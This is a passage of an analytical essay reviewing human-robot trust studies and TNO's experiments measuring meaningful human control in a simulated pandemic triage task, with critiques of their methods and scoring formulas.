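Researchers need to know how reliable a machine is to judge whether people's trust in it is calibrated. The Kox studies mostly measure whether trust returns, rather than whether it is calibrated.

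Students raised their rating of the partner's ability from 2.4 to 3.0 after hearing that its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. If anything, the news should have lowered the rating, because the sensor would be just as weak at the next explosive. Some students' written answers suggest that they judged the partner separately from its equipment and credited it with making sensible decisions based on bad readings. This makes sense for a soldier with a hand-held detector, who can ask for a better one, but someone walking behind a robot with a built-in sensor is still at risk from the bad readings. An apology that restores trust in such a robot could make calibration worse, because people would follow it more readily when doing so was no safer than before.

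The choice explanation had the opposite effect, and the benevolence score fell to 2.7. The students had just learned that their partner put speed before their safety, so the lower score was an accurate response, even though it looks like a failed repair.

Kox and colleagues say they want calibrated trust, not maximum trust, and that a fall in trust can be a sensible reaction to bad behaviour. In their view, both explanations clarified what the partner was able and willing to do, which helps people judge its real qualities and priorities. This is convincing for the choice but less so for the error, where the ability rating moved in the opposite direction to the information. They could reply that the rating still ended a full point below its starting level, and that 3.0 may be about right for a partner that has avoided one explosive and missed another. Nobody can settle whether 3.0 is right,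 because the sensor in the game had no true detection rate. A direct test would compare how often people follow two robots that give the same apology, one of which misses one explosive in fifty and the other one in three.

The percentages in the 2022 study raise a similar problem. Both drones gave one piece of good advice and then one piece of bad advice, yet participants put more trust in the one that gave percentages. This is defensible, since a drone that reports 70% certainty gives its user more to work with than one that simply reports a clear floor. But the experimenters had scripted the figures, so participants were responding to the appearance of candour. Kox and colleagues warn that humanlike behaviour such as apologising can lead people to trust an agent for qualities they imagine in it, when they should judge it by their experience of it.

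Participants in these experiments also had little chance to act on their distrust. In the 2024 and 2025 studies they had to follow their partner closely, and in the 2022 study they watched a video. In the 2021 study they stated how likely they were to take the advice but did not have to carry it out.

### Measuring reliance against performance

An experiment in Verhagen's dissertation, carried out with Neerincx and two others, comes closer to testing calibration. Eighty participants searched a simulated disaster area for victims together with a software agent called RescueBot. Three times it forecast rain and advised them to take shelter or carry on. Anyone caught in the open lost ten points. The advice was right the first time, wrong the second and right the third, so RescueBot's running accuracy was 100%, then 50%, then 67%. After the wrong advice, every participant received an apology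 with an explanation. The experiment varied how much the participant and RescueBot depended on each other, from working separately to having to move every obstacle and victim together.

Trust rose and fell with accuracy in all four groups. The correlation was stronger in the two groups whose members could or had to act jointly with RescueBot (0.60 and 0.69) than in the two that worked separately (0.42 and 0.40). Only in the joint-action groups did trust end significantly below its starting level, which is appropriate because RescueBot's accuracy had dropped from 100% to 67%. Verhagen calls this "first evidence" that working closely with a machine helps people calibrate their trust. However, RescueBot gave only three pieces of advice, and a correlation can show that trust moved in the right direction but not that it reached the right level.

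The software also logged whether participants followed the advice. The reported averages imply that 58 of the 80 followed the first advice, 60 followed the second, which was wrong, and 68 followed the third. More people followed RescueBot after its mistake than before it, although their average trust was lower. An assessor with only the trust questionnaires would have predicted the opposite. The most likely reason for the increase is that the third advice was to take shelter, which appealed to anyone who had just lost points in the rain.

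For firefighting robots, Verhagen proposes a more demanding measure, developed with a focus group of five experts. The robot would sometimes wrongly classify a morally sensitive decision as one it could make itself, and the researchers would count how often the person stepped in.

In a later experiment, 72 participants worked with simulated firefighting agents that allocated each decision to themselves or to the participant, who could overrule the allocation. Some participants received no explanation, some saw which features had weighed most in the allocation, and some saw the possible consequences of the decision. Those who saw the consequences disagreed with the agent more and took back more decisions, especially when more was morally at stake. Participants also placed more moral trust in an agent that left more decisions to them.

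## Testing whether people are in control

Trust ratings measure what people think of a machine, but an assessor who has to approve a human-machine team also needs to know whether the people in it have control. TNO researchers proposed three measures of control and tried them in a simulated hospital.

### Three measures

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues set out the measures in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), and Van den Bosch and colleagues later gave them their current names.

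*Subjective control* is people's sense and judgement that they had control. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, and by showing people some of the team's decisions afterwards and asking whether they are content with them. *Normative control* means that the team's decisions follow guidelines from an outside authority, such as a hospital's triage protocol or a military force's rules of engagement. Researchers measure it as the share of decisions that an expert considers compliant.

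*Moral control* means that the team's decisions follow the person's own values. Those values matter when the guidelines give no answer. For example, a protocol may favour younger patients and fit patients, which leaves a doctor to choose between a fit old patient and an unfit young one. Researchers use value elicitation before the task to find out what the person would prioritise, then check the team's decisions against the answers.

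Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance with guidelines a "weak measure" of control because a team can comply by accident. They also argue that systematic and sustained compliance generally does demonstrate control. Sustained compliance is unlikely to be luck, but it can still occur without control. Suppose a triage machine ignores everything the doctor tells it and sends severely ill patients to intensive care because its programmer thought that sensible. If the guidelines happen to require the same, the team gets a perfect normative score every day, although the doctor could not have changed a single decision. An experimenter could detect this by having the doctor change her instructions halfway through and checking whether the decisions change too. Neither of TNO's triage studies included such a step.

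### A hospital in place of a battlefield

In the simulation, the participant is the doctor on duty during a pandemic. Sixteen patients arrive in quick succession, and the doctor sends each one to intensive care, to an ordinary ward, or home. The version that Van den Bosch and colleagues used has three intensive care beds and six ward beds. A card describes each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, profession and family situation. Patients get worse while they wait, and some may die before the doctor reaches them. Participants first work alone and then try three ways of working with a software agent.

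In the advice design, the agent presents statistics about earlier patients and makes a recommendation, but the doctor makes every decision. In the divided-work design, the agent handles the clear cases and passes the hard ones to the doctor, for example when two similar patients need the same bed. The doctor can also take over patients from the agent. In the delegated design, which is a form of prior control, the agent triages everyone according to priorities it elicited beforehand, and the doctor can watch but not intervene.

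Van den Bosch and colleagues chose triage because the decisions have moral implications, people could use the help, and the work allows several kinds of collaboration. They ran their experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared "code black", the point at which hospitals would have to ration care on non-medical grounds. Public debate about it was heated, so participants had reason to take the task seriously. A doctor in this position, like an officer under rules of engagement, has little time and guidelines that don't cover every case.

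However, nobody in the simulated hospital is trying to deceive the doctor. She can trust that a patient marked as severely ill is, but what looks like a fishing boat approaching a warship may be something else. The doctor also works without a chain of command and decides how to distribute help, while an officer may have to decide whether to kill. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn against drawing final conclusions from their simplified task, even about real hospitals. Conclusions about weapons would need much more evidence.

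### How the agent scored a patient

In the 2021 study, the agent used a simple formula for both divided work and delegated decisions. Severe symptoms scored 3, average symptoms 2 and mild symptoms 1. In a questionnaire, the doctor stated whether to prioritise patients by age, profession, gender or family situation, and in which direction. For each preference she expressed, the agent added 0.25 to a patient's score if the patient matched it and subtracted 0.25 if not. A total of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, 1.5 or more but less than 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant treatment at home.

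Suppose the doctor favours people under 60, health workers, women and parents. The table shows what happens to patients who match all or none of these preferences.

| Symptoms | Preferences matched | Score | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | None | 3 − 1 = 2 | Ward |
| Average | All four | 2 + 1 = 3 | Intensive care |
| Average | None | 2 − 1 = 1 | Home |
| Mild | All four | 1 + 1 = 2 | Ward |

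A severely ill 70-year-old bus driver with no children therefore goes to the ward, while a 40-year-old nurse with two children and average symptoms goes to intensive care. If the nurse had been only mildly ill, she would have scored the same as the bus driver.

The doctor said whom she would favour, but she was not asked by how much. The researchers chose the figure of 0.25, which meant that four social preferences could together outweigh the difference between severe and average symptoms. The doctor may not have wanted this. When values are elicited this way, the programmer decides how much weight each one gets.

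For the later experiment, Van den Bosch and colleagues added fitness to the formula, scaled the adjustments to a total between −1 and +1, and raised the thresholds to 3 for intensive care and 2 for the ward. Under these rules, a severely ill patient with even a slightly negative adjustment goes to the ward while intensive care beds are empty. In one of their examples, the participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. Of two patients with moderate symptoms and low fitness, a single male librarian of 28 scores 1.2 and goes home, while a married nurse of 62 scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed.

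### Seven health professionals

Van der Waa and colleagues tried the three designs with seven health professionals in November 2020. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance for the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. They thought aloud during the task, and an interviewer then questioned them about it. On average, they rated the scenario's realism 76 out of 100.

Five of the seven participants ranked advice first, mainly because it let them make every decision themselves. Six ranked delegation last. The seventh preferred delegation, but only if the doctor could overrule the agent, which would have made it a different design. All seven tried the designs in the same order, with delegation at the end, so they may have ranked it lower because they were tired or because they had just lost the control they had in the earlier designs.

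The experts had mixed opinions of dividing the work with the agent. They liked the speed and the option to take patients back, and one deliberately left patients with the agent so that those patients would get care sooner. But the agent could fill the last intensive care bed while the doctor was still thinking about her own patient. Several experts therefore felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, which used up the time the division was supposed to save. Two others had seen the agent follow their priorities, so they left it to work and felt no such pressure.

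None of the experts felt that setting values beforehand gave them control. Some did not feel in control of the agent even though they agreed it had followed their priorities. They also felt less responsible for the patients when the agent decided. These findings fit poorly with the broad NATO definition, under which advance choices can count as control.

The experts praised the agent's explanations afterwards but seldom read them during the task. One of them said of the delegated design, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Several asked for pictures instead of text.

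There were also signs of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. When the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many of the experts took this as a reason to change their decision. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". But the researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten people without medical expertise, who had the easier task of judging the patients as if beds were unlimited.

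Van der Waa and colleagues point out that explanations are supposed to prevent this kind of overtrust, but a person who already trusts the agent too much sees no need to read them. They describe this bias as a possibility, and the interviews can't establish more than that. To measure it, an experimenter would have to plant wrong advice and count how often people followed it.

The experts felt most in control with the design in which the agent was quietly changing their minds, which makes it difficult to rely on subjective control.

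### Twenty-one lay participants

Van den Bosch and colleagues then applied all three measures to 21 people with higher education and no medical background, aged 19 to 47. To judge compliance, they asked an ambulance nurse with more than twenty years' experience to mark which decisions the guidelines allowed for each of the 64 patient cards.

Overall, 54% of the decisions complied. Compliance was highest with divided work, followed by advice. Delegation came third and did not differ significantly from working alone. The number of patients who survived the first simulated day was also highest with advice and divided work, and delegation again did not differ significantly from working alone (p = 0.06).

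The method partly explains the low overall figure. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free, so a participant whose intensive care unit was full could not comply for the next severe case. A participant might also have sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save a bed for somebody worse. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many did so, but concede that their design cannot confirm it. Such a participant would have lost points for thinking ahead, which is a large part of being in control.

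The comparison between designs has weaknesses too. Everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement with advice and divided work may have come from practice. The researchers also used a different series of patients for each of the four ways of working. They describe the series as similar, but if the patients in the delegated round were harder to place within the guidelines, that alone would have lowered its score. Rotating the series among the designs would have removed this problem.

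The agent's formula may partly explain why delegation did poorly. Participants were told to follow the guidelines and use their own values only where the guidelines fell short, but the agent added their preferences to every patient's score. The guidelines favoured younger patients, and the agent reversed this for participants who preferred older ones. In such a case, the more faithfully the agent carries out the participant's wishes, the worse the team scores on normative control. An assessor would have to decide beforehand which of the two measures takes priority.

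Participants also rated their moral load, the burden of making difficult moral choices, lower when they delegated than in any other round, including the one in which they worked alone. A manufacturer could present this as a benefit to overworked staff, but it could equally mean that participants had stopped treating the decisions as their own. Several told the experimenter that they felt less involved.

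### The abstract and the results

In the abstract, Van den Bosch and colleagues write that participants who had advice or divided the work "were able to exercise more control". They also conclude that the three measures can be a practical way to assess meaningful human control. Their results only partly support this.

Neither participants' self-rated control nor their contentment with the decisions differed significantly between the designs. The researchers still describe their measurements of subjective control as sensitive enough to detect differences, largely because ratings of moral load, and of how likeable and believable participants found each round, did differ. But a person can dislike a task or find it implausible and still be in control of it.

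The analysis of self-rated control included only 19 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The questions may also have been the wrong ones. Participants rated whether they had kept an overview, whether they had felt time pressure, whether most decisions had been appropriate and whether care had been well distributed, but not whether they could have changed what the agent did. As the researchers acknowledge, somebody with no influence could agree that care was well distributed. The interviews with the seven professionals covered influence directly, which may be why delegation fared so much worse there.

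On the moral measure, a decision scored +1 if it agreed with the participant's stated values, −1 if it conflicted with them and 0 if it was unrelated. The average scores were −0.02 for working alone, 0.12 for advice, −0.22 for divided work and −0.14 for delegation. None differed significantly from zero or from the others.

The delegation figure gives the most reason to doubt the measure, because the agent used the participant's own stated priorities and its decisions should have scored clearly above zero. The scoring method is probably part of the problem. If a participant favoured married patients, for example, a married patient scored +1 in intensive care, 0 on the ward and −1 at home. There were only three intensive care beds for sixteen patients, so few favoured patients could score +1.

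Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame the way they elicited people's values. They had asked people directly whether, for example, gender should matter when beds are scarce, and they now think such questions do not prompt enough reflection. They suggest conversations about moral beliefs, or immersive situations in which people's actions reveal their values. Either would take longer than a questionnaire, which is a drawback if every operator must do it before a mission.

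Only normative control therefore distinguished between the designs, and the researchers call that measure weak. The experiment shows assessors which parts of the method need fixing, but it does not yet provide a test that a navy could use to accept or reject a system.

### Looking for the reasons behind an outcome

A study of firefighting robots addresses accidental compliance more directly. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) asked the five experts in their focus group how to measure control when a robot leaves moral decisions to a person and makes the others itself. The triage studies divided the work in a similar way. The experts thought good outcomes could help verify control, but that the level of control depended on the reasons behind those outcomes.

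Verhagen and colleagues therefore concentrate on tracing, the condition that somebody in the chain understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does. They propose to measure it through people's situation awareness and performance, using their responses during and after a simulation, and then to interview them about why things turned out as they did. In triage, this would distinguish a doctor who left a patient with the agent because she had checked its decision from one who had not noticed the patient, although both would get the same normative score. However, the focus group produced only a proposal, which five experts agreed sounded useful but did not test.

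Even a good measure is of limited use if every laboratory applies it to a different task. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Verhagen and colleagues argue that the field has no agreed requirements for research and no central record of its methods. Its simulated test environments range from flat grids to virtual reality, and researchers have used most of them only once or twice. They give the example of two trust studies, one in a three-dimensional shooter game and the other in a two-dimensional rescue task, whose results would have been easier to compare in a shared environment. They also see a weak link between research and practice. They propose a common classification of tasks, a library of team design patterns, standard templates for describing studies, and test environments with exchangeable parts.

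TNO published the software for the 2021 triage study, and its researchers used the task again, which is uncommon for a test environment. But between the two studies they changed the participants, the source of the evidence and the agent's scoring formula. The professionals disliked delegation, while the lay participants' control ratings did not differ significantly, and nobody could tell which of the changes was responsible.

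TNO has since turned to measuring how AI systems behave once they are in use. In November 2026, Engineers Online's *TNO ontwikkelt meetinstrument om verantwoord gedrag van AI te controleren* (2026) reported that TNO was developing an instrument to measure how far AI systems keep to preset values, such as privacy and safety, in practice. TNO's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of its work, describes methods for finding out which values matter, building them into a system's design and checking them while the system is running. It mentions no military application. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* describes a related research programme that is meant to produce methods for every domain and treats meaningful human control as essential.

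Monitoring during use would improve on a single afternoon in a simulator, because an operator's values, the guidelines and the machine can all change after approval. But an instrument that compares behaviour with preset values measures compliance, as the nurse's 64 cards did. For a military system, an assessor would also need to record what the operator knew, what she tried to change and whether the machine responded.
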